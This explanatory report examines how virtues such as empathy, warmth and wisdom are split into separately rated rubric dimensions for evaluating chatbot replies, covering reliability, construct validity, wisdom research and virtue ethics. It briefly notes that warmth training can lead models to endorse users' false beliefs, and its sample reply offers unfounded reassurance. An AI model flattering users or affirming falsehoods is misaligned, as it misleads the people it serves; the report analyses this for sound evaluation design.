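# Splitting character virtues into separately rated dimensions for AI evaluation

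## What it means to rate a virtue in parts

An evaluator rates a virtue such as empathy, warmth or wisdom in parts by dividing it into several *dimensions*, writing instructions for each, and having people or AI systems score each one separately. Psychologists have rated therapists' empathy since the 1960s. Researchers now rate the replies of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, in much the same way, sometimes in benchmarks that compare many models on a list of character traits. Several scores take more work to collect and interpret than one, so they are worth using only if they provide information that a single score leaves out.

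Empathy is a *construct*, a quality that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly, and treats LLM capabilities as constructs too. Asking a model about itself does not solve the problem, because a chatbot may describe itself on a questionnaire as very agreeable and then "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks", as the researcher Gregory Serapio-García said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025).

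Evaluators of empathy therefore mostly score what a model writes. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) set aside empathy as a trait and study how words may make someone feel understood. A high score on such a scale describes the reply and doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Whoever gives the score is a *rater*. When the rater is an LLM working from a written prompt, researchers call it an *LLM judge*.

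### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they failed a licensing exam again and have not told their spouse. Reply A is affectionate: "Oh, my dear, I'm so sorry you're hurting. You are stronger than you know, and everything will work out." Reply B has no endearments: "You've failed it again, and now you're also afraid of telling your spouse. What do you think they would say?"

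To score the two replies in parts, an evaluator needs a *rubric*, the written instructions that define each dimension and its score levels. The description or example that fixes what one level means is an *anchor*. A small rubric for this case, with the scores that a careful rater might give, could look like this:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings | Passes over how the user feels | Names or alludes to a feeling | Also expresses concern for the user | 2 | 1 |
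| Understands the specifics | Would fit almost any bad news | Mentions the exam or the spouse | Connects the details and infers what they mean for the user | 0 | 2 |
| Invites more | Asks nothing about the user's experience | Asks a general question | Asks about something particular to the user's situation | 0 | 2 |

The three dimensions loosely follow EPITOME, a framework that Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists and presented in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). EPITOME divides expressed empathy into emotional reactions (the responder's own warmth or concern), interpretations (a stated understanding of the other person's experience) and explorations (questions about what the person has not said). Raters mark each as absent, weak or strong, for a total score out of 6. Sample replies to someone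 who writes that an anxiety attack is coming on illustrate the levels. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it only mentions understanding, while "This must be terrifying" is a strong one because it specifies what the responder has understood. "What happened?" is a weak exploration, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is a strong one.

Each score in the table is a *sub-score*, and the pattern of high and low sub-scores is a *profile*. Reply A has the profile 2, 0, 0 and Reply B the profile 1, 2, 2. A single empathy score could easily hide this difference. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), for example, has an LLM judge rate the empathy of each reply from 1 to 10, where a score of 7 or more requires clear added value, such as warmth, attunement or reassurance. A judge could award Reply A a 7 for warmth and reassurance and Reply B a 7 for attunement. The study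 scores specificity and engagement under a separate prompt, which would reveal part of the difference, but someone who read only the empathy score would conclude that the two replies were equally good. Adding up the sub-scores would distinguish the replies, with 2 for A and 5 for B, but the totals wouldn't show a developer which part of Reply A to fix.

People on real support forums also seem to respond differently to different parts of empathy. Sharma and colleagues trained a language model to apply EPITOME and ran it over 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support platform. People seeking help gave strongly empathic replies 45% more likes than replies without empathy. But replies with strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes than replies with no exploration, and 47% more answers. A single empathy score would have hidden this difference. These are correlations, and nobody assigned replies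 at random, so they do not prove that asking a question reduces a reply's likes.

### Why evaluators split a virtue

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric, like the table above, scores several dimensions separately, often on graded scales. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Rubrics that go beyond a holistic score are attractive mainly because they help diagnose problems. A developer whose model keeps producing replies like A can see that they offer plenty of sympathy but don't attend to the user's situation.

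Splitting can also make the rater's task clearer. A rater asked "How empathic is this reply?" must decide what empathy includes. In *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), the LLM judge instead checks whether a reply acknowledges feelings, reflects the user's experience accurately, stays respectful and non-judgmental, conveys warmth, and keeps to safe conversational boundaries. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses six dimensions, three of which describe things to avoid: unsolicited advice, turning the talk towards oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions. Using separate scales, a rater can record that a message is kind but gives unwanted advice, and whoever uses the scores can decide how to weigh the two. On a single scale, the rater would have to make that decision privately.

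Developers can also use sub-scores as feedback in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high reward, but a single number gives little information about what earned it. Chen, Han and colleagues argue that structured criteria provide a denser signal. People can also use feedback on separate parts. When Sharma and colleagues gave three participants simple feedback based on EPITOME, the average empathy of their replies rose from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. This small demonstration had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether feedback on a single score would have helped as much.

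In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and found that 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite of several abilities. They advise benchmark developers to measure the components separately, but accept that combining measures can help where no single one is adequate.

### What a split claims

An evaluator who reports three sub-scores instead of a total also claims that raters can score each part reliably, that each score measures what its label describes, and that each part provides information the others don't. These claims can fail separately. Raters might agree on "invites more" but disagree on "understands the specifics". They might agree on both but judge "understands the specifics" by the length of the reply. Or all three scores might accurately measure the same thing, which would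 make two of them redundant.

Writers of rubrics often take the last claim for granted. Chen, Han and colleagues include it in their definition of a rubric, in which the criteria form "mutually independent units". *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which evaluates emotional support from LLMs, instructs raters to score each dimension independently, because a reply can be warm without helping the user regulate their emotions, or help with that while sounding cold. The instruction is sensible, but it isn't evidence that raters follow it. A rater charmed by the endearments in Reply A may score it higher on every dimension, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Under *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), anyone who reports several scores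 should demonstrate that they are both reliable and distinct.

Distinct scores may still move together. The usual measure of how far they do is the *correlation*, written *r*. For scores *x* and *y* on the same set of replies, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation between two sub-scores runs from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where they have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise together in a straight line. Different quantities can be correlated, as height and weight are in adults. A model that attends to users' circumstances may well also ask better questions, so a positive correlation between those two sub-scores does not refute the split. The split becomes hard to justify when the correlation is so high that, once an evaluator allows for error in the ratings, the second score adds nothing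 to the first.

### Reliability

*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when a rating is repeated or another rater gives it. In classical test theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score, which is the average over endless repetitions, and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. At a reliability of 0.8, four fifths of the variation in scores among replies comes from differences in true scores and one fifth from random error. What counts as a repetition depends on the claim being tested. Running the same LLM judge twice on Reply B tests whether that judge is consistent. Testing whether the score depends on the rater requires a second judge or a person.

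Correlation doesn't fully measure agreement between raters. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. A weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

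Kumar and colleagues compared three experts who rated 200 conversations under four frameworks, including EPITOME. The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.76 for explorations (whether a response tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings) and 0.29 for interpretations (whether it communicates an understanding of them). Raters can point to a question on the page, but they have to judge whether a sentence conveys understanding. In the exam example, the dimension that best separates the two replies, in the middle row of the table, may also be the one on which raters agree least.

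### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that tried, between 1950 and 1954, to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to defend an interpretation of scores when there is no outside standard to check them against, as was the case for many personality tests. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) brought the older kinds of validity together under construct validity. He argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, rather than of the test.

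Cronbach and Meehl illustrate their method with an invented example. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. The investigator cannot tell which from one correlation, so he collects more. The test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists call agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing *convergent validity*, and evidence that scores meant for different things differ *discriminant validity*. Evaluators who split a virtue into parts need both kinds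 of evidence for each part.

Messick named two ways a score can fail. The assessment may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as an empathy scale would if it counted only tender language and so missed most of what Reply B does. It may also measure something extraneous, as when raters give longer replies higher marks for understanding. He added that what counts as extraneous is open to dispute. Skill in explaining mathematics might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Similarly, whether Reply A's endearments are evidence of empathy or a distraction depends on how the evaluator has defined empathy.

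### Agreement on the wrong thing

Scores can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two raters both judge empathy by counting endearments and reassurances. If they give identical scores to a hundred replies, their correlation and kappa are both 1, even though the count is a poor measure of empathy. Adding a third rater with the same habit would make the scores look more reliable without correcting them, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not shared ones.

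*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a real case from a system in which several AI agents work together. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the original way, so a better judge would not have helped. The mismatch also affected the compared conditions unequally, which biased the result rather than just adding noise.

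In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between steadiness and validity directly. They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits altered only the style or wording, which a good judge should ignore. Others made the claim bolder or broader, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins, and a good judge should react to those. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that left the right answer unchanged, but revised them after only 31.9% of the edits that changed it.

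A high score for steadiness does not imply a high score for sensitivity, since a judge that returned the same verdict for everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. These judges were rating overclaiming in science, and judges of empathy may be more or less responsive. But an evaluator who knows only that two judges agree on Reply B's score for "understands the specifics" cannot tell whether either would have noticed if the reply had not mentioned the spouse.

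## Deciding what parts a virtue has

EPITOME provides a list of parts for empathy. Warmth and wisdom each have several competing lists, and an evaluator needs some idea of what a part is to choose among them. Friendliness, for example, could be an effect of a warm character, a component of warmth, or a requirement for being called warm. Scores for the parts should correlate differently under each interpretation, so the same data can be evidence against a split under one interpretation but not under another.

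### Symptoms, ingredients and conditions

In a *reflective* construct, the parts are effects of one underlying trait. On this view, a warm disposition makes a person greet strangers, speak gently and offer help. If the trait and all the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the usual model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the score for part i, η is the trait, λᵢ (the *loading*) is how strongly the trait affects that score, and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. If those other influences are unrelated to the trait and to one another, the correlation between two parts is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A correlation near zero means that at least one loading is near zero, so at least one score has almost nothing to do with the trait. That is why low correlations count against a reflective split.

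Before taking a low correlation between two scores as evidence that they measure separate qualities, an evaluator should rule out measurement error and a lack of variation among the chatbots. Two scores with a reliability of 0.5 each will correlate only half as strongly as the qualities they measure. And if ten chatbots are all equally polite, their politeness cannot correlate with anything.

In a *formative* construct, the parts are ingredients. Socioeconomic status is the standard example: researchers combine income, education and occupation to arrive at it. Someone who loses a well-paid job loses status but keeps the same education. The model runs the other way:

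η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ,

where each γ is the weight of an ingredient and ζ is whatever the listed ingredients leave out. Nothing in this equation requires the ingredients to correlate with one another, so low correlations are no evidence against it. They even make separate scores more useful, because nobody could guess one ingredient from another.

If a virtue is treated as formative, meaning that its parts define it, correlations between the parts can't reveal a bad list. An evaluator could add up friendliness, spelling and reply length and call the total warmth. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) argue that researchers cannot justify treating a construct as formative without looking at the outcomes it is supposed to predict, and that its interpretation can change with the outcome they choose. For warmth, affection may deserve the largest weight if the outcome is how comforted users feel,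 but asking a good question may matter more if the outcome is whether users decide what to do next.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, consider the division into reflective and formative too simple, and distinguish causal indicators, composite indicators and covariates. If an evaluator defines an empathy total as the sum of three sub-scores, the total is a composite, and its relation to the sub-scores is true by definition. If the evaluator believes that attention to detail and good questions together produce a further quality, such as the user's sense of being understood, that is a causal claim and could be false. Reply length would be a covariate if it affected that sense of being understood without being part of empathy. Some critics reject formative measurement altogether because, they argue, scores don't cause the thing they measure. They would treat each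 ingredient as a small reflective construct with several indicators of its own.

The remaining possibility is that the parts are conditions that must all hold. This report calls such a construct *conjunctive*. A driving licence works this way, because an excellent theory test does not make up for failing the road test. Here too the parts may or may not correlate, but the correlations determine how often the whole occurs. Suppose there are five conditions, and a fifth of responses meet each one. About one response in 3,000 will meet all five if the conditions are independent, compared with one in five if they are perfectly correlated.

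| Relation | Example | Predicted correlations between parts | Effect of dropping a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | A warm disposition shows in greetings, tone and offers of help | Positive, and fixed by the loadings | The score becomes less precise |
| Formative | Income, education and occupation make up status | Any | The total means something else |
| Conjunctive | A licence requires a theory test and a road test | Any, though higher ones make passes more common | More cases pass |

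### Warmth: friendly or honest?

Social psychologists often describe impressions of people and groups on two dimensions. In the Stereotype Content Model, these are warmth, which is whether someone's intentions seem good, and competence, which is whether they seem able to carry them out. Friendliness and honesty both count as warmth on this definition, but a person can easily have one without the other. For example, a con artist is friendly but dishonest, and a blunt friend may be trustworthy but not very pleasant to be around.

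Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, separated morality from sociability, both of which are included in the older sense of warmth. They studied how people rate groups they belong to, using both existing groups and groups created for an experiment. Positive traits formed three distinct factors, or clusters of traits whose ratings tend to rise and fall together: morality, competence and sociability. When asked directly, participants said their group's morality mattered more than its competence or sociability. Leach (2014), in *Are we good (enough)?*, describes the moral qualities as honesty and trustworthiness. *Moral traits dominate group impression formation* assigns friendliness and likeability to sociability, and honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness to morality.

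Andrea Abele and colleagues reached a similar split in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (2016), using samples from Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States. They divide a broad dimension called communion into warmth and morality, so their "warmth" covers only the sociable half. Two evaluators who both report a warmth score may therefore be measuring different things. They also found that models with two broad dimensions and with four narrower ones both fitted the data well. An evaluator could use those results to defend either level of detail, and would have to choose between them on other grounds.

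These studies mostly concern how people see themselves and their own groups. They show that raters distinguish friendliness from honesty, which someone designing a rating scale needs to know, but they don't show how often people behave in a friendly way without being honest, or the reverse.

Some research on language models has not adopted the split. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied the impressions a model forms of the person writing to it. They had three small open-weight models write messages in the voice of users with given traits, drawn from 131 warmth terms and 104 competence terms. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the trait from the model's internal activity as it processed each message. At their best, the warmth probes scored between 75 and 90 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. Human annotators who compared pairs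 of messages also largely agreed with the intended warmth (kappa = 0.75).

Warmth in this study is a single quality with two levels, high and low. The low-warmth terms include "double-faced", which describes a moral failing rather than an unfriendly manner. In the example message for a "double-faced, dominating" user, a customer demands immediate and perfect answers because they are paying. The customer is rude, but nothing in the message suggests deceit. A probe trained on such messages could do very well at detecting coldness without having to detect dishonesty, and the annotators' agreement would not reveal this, because they only judged which message was warmer. Deas and McKeown chose the two-dimensional model for its simplicity and long use. That is reasonable for a study of first impressions, but the model would be a poor choice for deciding whether a chatbot is trustworthy.

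In the exam example, Reply A told the user that "everything will work out", which the chatbot could not know. A rater of sociability might give the sentence full marks, while a rater of sincerity should mark it down. If a single warmth score covers both qualities, the reply's endearments can make up for its unfounded assurance.

### Wisdom: five criteria, three dimensions or two

The Berlin wisdom paradigm, which psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development began developing in the 1980s, treats wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct a life. Participants think aloud about a difficult problem facing an invented person, and raters score the transcript. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define five criteria, illustrated here with points that a good response to the girl's case might make:

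- *Factual knowledge* about human nature and the course of life: what often follows when people marry very young.
- *Procedural knowledge* about handling life's problems: how to advise a teenager who has not asked for advice.
- *Lifespan contextualism*, an awareness of how age, culture and personal history shape a problem: whether she is seriously ill, or has no family.
- *Value relativism*, a tolerance for different values: that her community may see early marriage differently.
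- *Recognition and management of uncertainty*: that nobody can know how she will feel at 25, and that she still has to decide something.

The *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes how the project assigned separate raters to each of its five criteria. The project advertised in newspapers for people who often gave advice and had experience of evaluating texts. All the raters trained together for about five hours, and then the trainers divided them into groups of at least two and gave each group one criterion at random. From then on, each group worked only on its own criterion and received no information about the other four. Its members discussed what an ideal response would look like and practised until their ratings matched the project's standard.

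Each rater scores only one criterion, so a rater's opinion of a speaker's knowledge cannot influence that same rater's score for tolerance. The criteria still correlate, at between 0.50 and 0.77 in the studies that Baltes and Staudinger review. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) had ten trained students rate transcripts from 94 Austrian adults, with two students per criterion, and found correlations between 0.39 and 0.76. Some of the correlation may be real, since people who know a lot about life may also be more alert to its uncertainties. But all the raters read the same transcripts, and a long, fluent answer could have impressed them all.

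The highest of these correlations, between factual knowledge and contextualism, raises doubts about separating those two criteria. The ratings from the two students who scored contextualism correlated at only 0.47, and those from the two who scored factual knowledge at 0.68. Averaging each pair's ratings makes the scores more reliable, but random error would still limit the correlation between the two criteria to about 0.72, even if they measured the same thing. The observed correlation was 0.76. The sample is too small for the difference to mean much, but these data give no sign that raters could tell the two criteria apart, even though each had its own definition.

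The Berlin researchers call a response wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for instance above 5 on each 7-point scale. They describe factual and procedural knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for wisdom. With a cutoff of 5, a response with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3 is not wise and one with five 6s is, although the first has the higher total. Wise responses are therefore rare. Clinical psychologists, whose work consists largely of such problems, averaged only 3.8. Glück and colleagues instead added up the ten ratings, which allows a strength to offset a weakness.

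A conjunctive rule also requires raters to be very accurate. If they correctly recognise a high score nine times out of ten on each criterion, and their mistakes are independent, a wise response will pass all five only 59% of the time.

Baltes and Staudinger considered adding the intention to use wisdom for the good of oneself and others. They had previously treated it as accompanying all the criteria, and worried that readers would think they had left it out. Results from Glück and colleagues suggest that this worry was justified. Berlin scores correlated at −0.01 with a questionnaire on concern for other people, while three self-report measures of wisdom correlated with it at 0.26 to 0.39. Questionnaires tend to correlate with each other, which may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who thinks that caring about others is part of wisdom cannot assume that the five criteria cover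 it.

Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale treats concern for others as a separate dimension. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes the three dimensions as a desire to understand the deeper meaning of events (cognitive), a willingness to look at things from different perspectives (reflective), and sympathetic love for others (affective, or compassionate). Ardelt thinks the reflective dimension helps the other two develop. This is a fourth kind of relation, in which one part causes the others, and it also predicts positive correlations.

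In *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* (2018), García-Campayo, del Hoyo and colleagues tested the scale on 624 Spanish adults, randomly split into two halves. The original grouping of questions did not reappear in the first half, so they built a new short version and tested it on the second. A model in which the reflective questions define a general factor, one quantity that affects all the answers, fitted somewhat better than a model with three correlated dimensions. But they kept the separate dimensions because the general factor accounted for only 53% of the variation that the questions shared, below their threshold of 70% to 85% for treating a scale as one-dimensional.

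Even a single dimension may need splitting. Glück and colleagues found that Ardelt's affective questions did not correlate well with one another, and suspected that they fell into at least three groups: active dislike of people, indifference to people's problems, and positive feeling for others. Someone can disagree with the statement that unhappy people are annoying and still feel no compassion for them. A rubric that defines warmth as the absence of coldness would have the same weakness.

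The *common wisdom model* was an attempt to agree on one list of the parts of wisdom. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) reports on a survey of wisdom researchers and a 2019 meeting in Toronto where participants worked through their disagreements. The resulting model has two components. *Perspectival metacognition* means monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking, for example by recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints and adapting to the context. *Moral aspirations* connect this thinking to moral aims. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, a reply to commentaries, discusses "jingle-jangle fallacies", the mistakes of assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing or that two with different names measure different things.

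A survey of experts is good evidence of what researchers mean by "wisdom", but much weaker evidence that the components are separable in people or that a rater could score them separately. More recently, Grossmann and Weststrate's *Navigating the Unknown* describes the field as moving from portraits of rare wise people to the processes behind sound judgement under uncertainty. This focus on processes makes wisdom easier to rate in a single response, but Glück and colleagues report Ardelt's objection that intelligent people may give very wise answers about a fictional life and act much less wisely in their own. The same could be true of a language model that answers test questions well.

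A study by Glück and colleagues bears on how much the choice of list matters. They gave Ardelt's scale, the Berlin task and two other questionnaires to 47 people whom acquaintances had nominated as wise and 123 others. To save money, they scored the Berlin task for only 94 of these people. Of the two other questionnaires, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers difficult experiences, emotional regulation, reminiscence, humour and openness, and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and a sense of unity with others.

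Correlations between the four measures ranged from 0.23 to 0.58. The Berlin score correlated only 0.23 to 0.30 with the questionnaires, which might reflect the difference between describing oneself and performing a task. But the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale and Ardelt's scale are both questionnaires, and they correlated just 0.26, so each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Reminiscence had a negative correlation with Ardelt's cognitive dimension (−0.22). A factor analysis produced three factors, roughly one each for the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, Ardelt's scale and the Berlin criteria. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.11 to 0.17.

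These low correlations would be disappointing if all four measures tracked one trait, but they are unsurprising if each measure defines wisdom by different parts. In that case, the scores are not interchangeable. The nominees did score higher on all four measures, so each seems to capture something that people recognise as wisdom. On the Berlin task, however, the difference became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* attributes inconsistent results in the field partly to researchers developing their own models and measures. An evaluator who says one language model is wiser than another should therefore list the parts the score covers, because a different list could reverse the ranking.

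### Whether the virtues come apart at all

Some philosophers would object to splitting virtue into parts at all. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether justice, temperance and piety are parts of virtue in the way that the nose and mouth are parts of a face, or in the way that pieces of gold are parts of a lump, differing only in size. Protagoras says they are like the parts of a face, and points out that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates pushes him towards the view that virtue is a single thing, a kind of knowledge, and that courage is the knowledge of what to fear. If that is right, separate scores for courage and justice measure the same quantity, and would correlate almost perfectly apart from measurement error.

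In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats the virtues as distinct but argues that nobody can fully have one without the rest, because each requires practical wisdom and anyone with practical wisdom has them all. John McDowell gave a modern version of the argument in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person has to be gentle with people's feelings but also see when someone's rights matter more, so full kindness requires fairness. If a user asks a chatbot for reassurance about cheating a business partner, a tender, supportive reply could earn a top score for warmth, even though a kind person would not have written it.

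Aristotle held that a person can't have one full virtue without having them all, but he accepted that natural virtues, the tendencies people have from birth, come separately. He also thought these tendencies can do harm without understanding. Ratings of replies measure something closer to natural virtue than to full virtue, so a chatbot's ratings can differ from one virtue to another even if Aristotle is right. His thesis also applies only to people of complete virtue, and the sample may include none, so we can't use it to predict correlations among ordinary people or chatbots.

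Later philosophers have argued for a still weaker connection between the virtues. Philippa Foot suggested in *Virtues and Vices* (1978) that courage may not act as a virtue in a bold murderer, just as a poison does not act as a poison everywhere it is found. Neera Badhwar argued in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996) that the virtues go together within a domain of life but not across domains, so someone might be kind and fair at work but neither at home. If this also holds for models, an evaluator who tests only customer-service conversations could find that two dimensions are correlated and wrongly expect the same in conversations about grief.

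The objection has more force against adding the scores. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin found in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* (2016) that people value sociability and competence highly in a moral person but less in an immoral one. This fits the con artist, whose charm makes matters worse. An evaluator can score friendliness and honesty separately without letting friendliness compensate for dishonesty, for example by requiring a minimum honesty score, as the Berlin researchers do for each of their criteria.

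### Whether description and evaluation come apart

Rubric writers often try to replace a word like "warm" with things a rater can point to, such as a named feeling or a question. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality *thick*, because they describe an action and evaluate it at once. Warmth and wisdom, in ordinary use, are also thick, whereas "good" and "right" are thin because they describe little.

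McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of a thick concept may be impossible to separate. Someone who neither shared nor understood the evaluative point of view would see no common feature in the things people call kind, so they could not apply the word correctly to new cases. If he is right, any purely descriptive checklist for warmth will eventually go wrong. For example, the question "Why did you hide this from your spouse?" is specific enough to earn the exam rubric's top score for inviting more, but it could easily be cruel.

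Other philosophers doubt that McDowell's conclusion follows. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) that a thick concept may combine a thin evaluation with a partly specified description. The description could then limit what counts as warm without listing every warm act. More importantly for an evaluator, McDowell's argument is about separating description from evaluation, not about separating one thick concept from another. It does not rule out dividing warmth into friendliness and honesty, provided that raters may use their understanding of both.

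The Berlin manual takes roughly this approach. Its raters discuss what an ideal response would contain and why, then compare each transcript with that ideal instead of counting mentions of culture or doubt. The drawback is that every score includes a value judgement, so the evaluator has to say whose it is. The objection applies most strongly to rubrics made up entirely of yes-or-no questions about the wording, especially when raters aren't told what the questions are for.

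### When more is not better

The exam rubric also assumes that a 2 is better than a 1, but Aristotle thought that each virtue of character lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. His discussion of friendliness seems to fit chatbots well. People at one extreme praise everything and never object because they want to please. Quarrelsome people, at the other extreme, object to everything and don't care whom they hurt. The virtuous person goes along with others when that is right and objects when it is not.

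Aristotle's mean depends on the person and the situation, so it can't be found by taking the midpoint of a scale. He notes that if ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, a trainer won't necessarily prescribe six, since that would be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Likewise, endearments that are welcome from an old friend may be unwelcome from software the user has just opened.

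If evaluators use a scale that rises with the amount of a quality that is best in moderation, they will misread their results. Suppose that five replies have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of affection, and that users rate their helpfulness at 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. The correlation between affection and helpfulness is zero, although affection predicts helpfulness perfectly. A developer might conclude that affection doesn't matter. A developer who tried to maximise the affection score would push the model towards the fifth reply. Training models to be warmer can also make them more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs.

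A two-sided scale, from too cold through fitting to too effusive, would solve part of the problem. The evaluator should then report how often each side occurs, because a model that is too cold half the time and too effusive the other half would average out to fitting. But Rosalind Hursthouse argued in *A False Doctrine of the Mean* (1981) that many failures of virtue are not a matter of too much or too little. Someone can be angry with the wrong person without being too angry. A reply can likewise show a suitable amount of affection but direct it at the wrong thing, for instance by admiring the user's courage in hiding the result from their spouse.

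The alternative is to define the top of the scale as the best response rather than the largest amount of a quality. The Berlin manual does this for value relativism. Raters should not give the highest score to someone who thinks that all values are equally good, because the ideal response also recognises that there may be some universal principles. Similarly, someone who gives up on making decisions because the future is unknown does not meet the manual's ideal for uncertainty. A higher score on such a scale means a better response, but raters have to judge what is fitting, which is harder than judging how much of a quality is present. This difficulty hardly arises for qualities that a reply can't have too much of, such as an accurate understanding of the user's situation, although a reply can still display that understanding too much.

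### Accepting or rejecting a candidate

Before writing a scale for a new dimension, an evaluator can put it through these checks:

1. **Relation.** Decide whether the dimension is a symptom, an ingredient or a condition of the virtue, and write down what correlation with the other dimensions would count against that choice.
2. **Name.** Compare the definition with those of similar dimensions, including dimensions with different names.
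3. **Contrast.** Write one response that is high on the dimension and low on all the others, and one that is the reverse. Both should be things that a model might plausibly write.
4. **Direction.** Ask whether there can be too much of it, and define the top of the scale accordingly.
5. **Judgement.** Find a case that satisfies the wording of the definition but that people who understand the virtue would reject. Revise the definition if such cases are common.
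6. **Outcome.** Name something that this dimension should predict and the others should not.

A possible fourth dimension for the exam rubric is "candour", defined as claiming no more than the chatbot can know. It would be an ingredient of warmth in the broad sense that includes honesty, so a low correlation with the other dimensions would not be a reason to leave it out. For example, "I have no way of knowing how this will turn out" is high on candour but scores 0 on acknowledging feelings, understanding the specifics and inviting more. Reply A, which acknowledges feelings and then promises that everything will work out, is close to the reverse. A chatbot could score well on candour by constantly adding disclaimers, so the top level should require it to be open about what it doesn't know and still help the user decide what to do. If the dimension works, it should predict how realistic users'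 expectations are after the conversation, which affection alone should not predict.

"Tenderness" would probably fail as a separate dimension. It is hard to write a reply that is tender but scores 0 for acknowledging feelings, because the top level of that dimension already requires an expression of concern. To record tenderness, an evaluator should either include it in that dimension or first remove concern from its definition.

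## What ratings of therapists' empathy showed

In the 1960s, psychotherapy researchers began scoring therapists on separate scales for empathy, warmth and genuineness. Each scale had its own anchors and a clearly different definition. But when researchers compared the scores, they struggled to show that raters could tell the three qualities apart, or that the empathy score depended on whether the therapist had understood the client.

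### From Rogers's conditions to rating scales

In 1957 the American psychologist Carl Rogers listed the conditions he considered necessary and sufficient for therapy to change someone's personality. Three of them describe the therapist. *Empathy* means sensing the client's hurt or pleasure as the client senses it, without forgetting that the feelings belong to someone else. *Unconditional positive regard* means valuing clients whatever they say or do. *Congruence* means that the therapist's outward responses match what he or she feels. Rogers wanted other researchers to test his theory. *Measuring the relationship conditions in person-centred and experiential psychotherapies* (Freire and Grafanaki, 2010) traces how they developed ways to score each condition.

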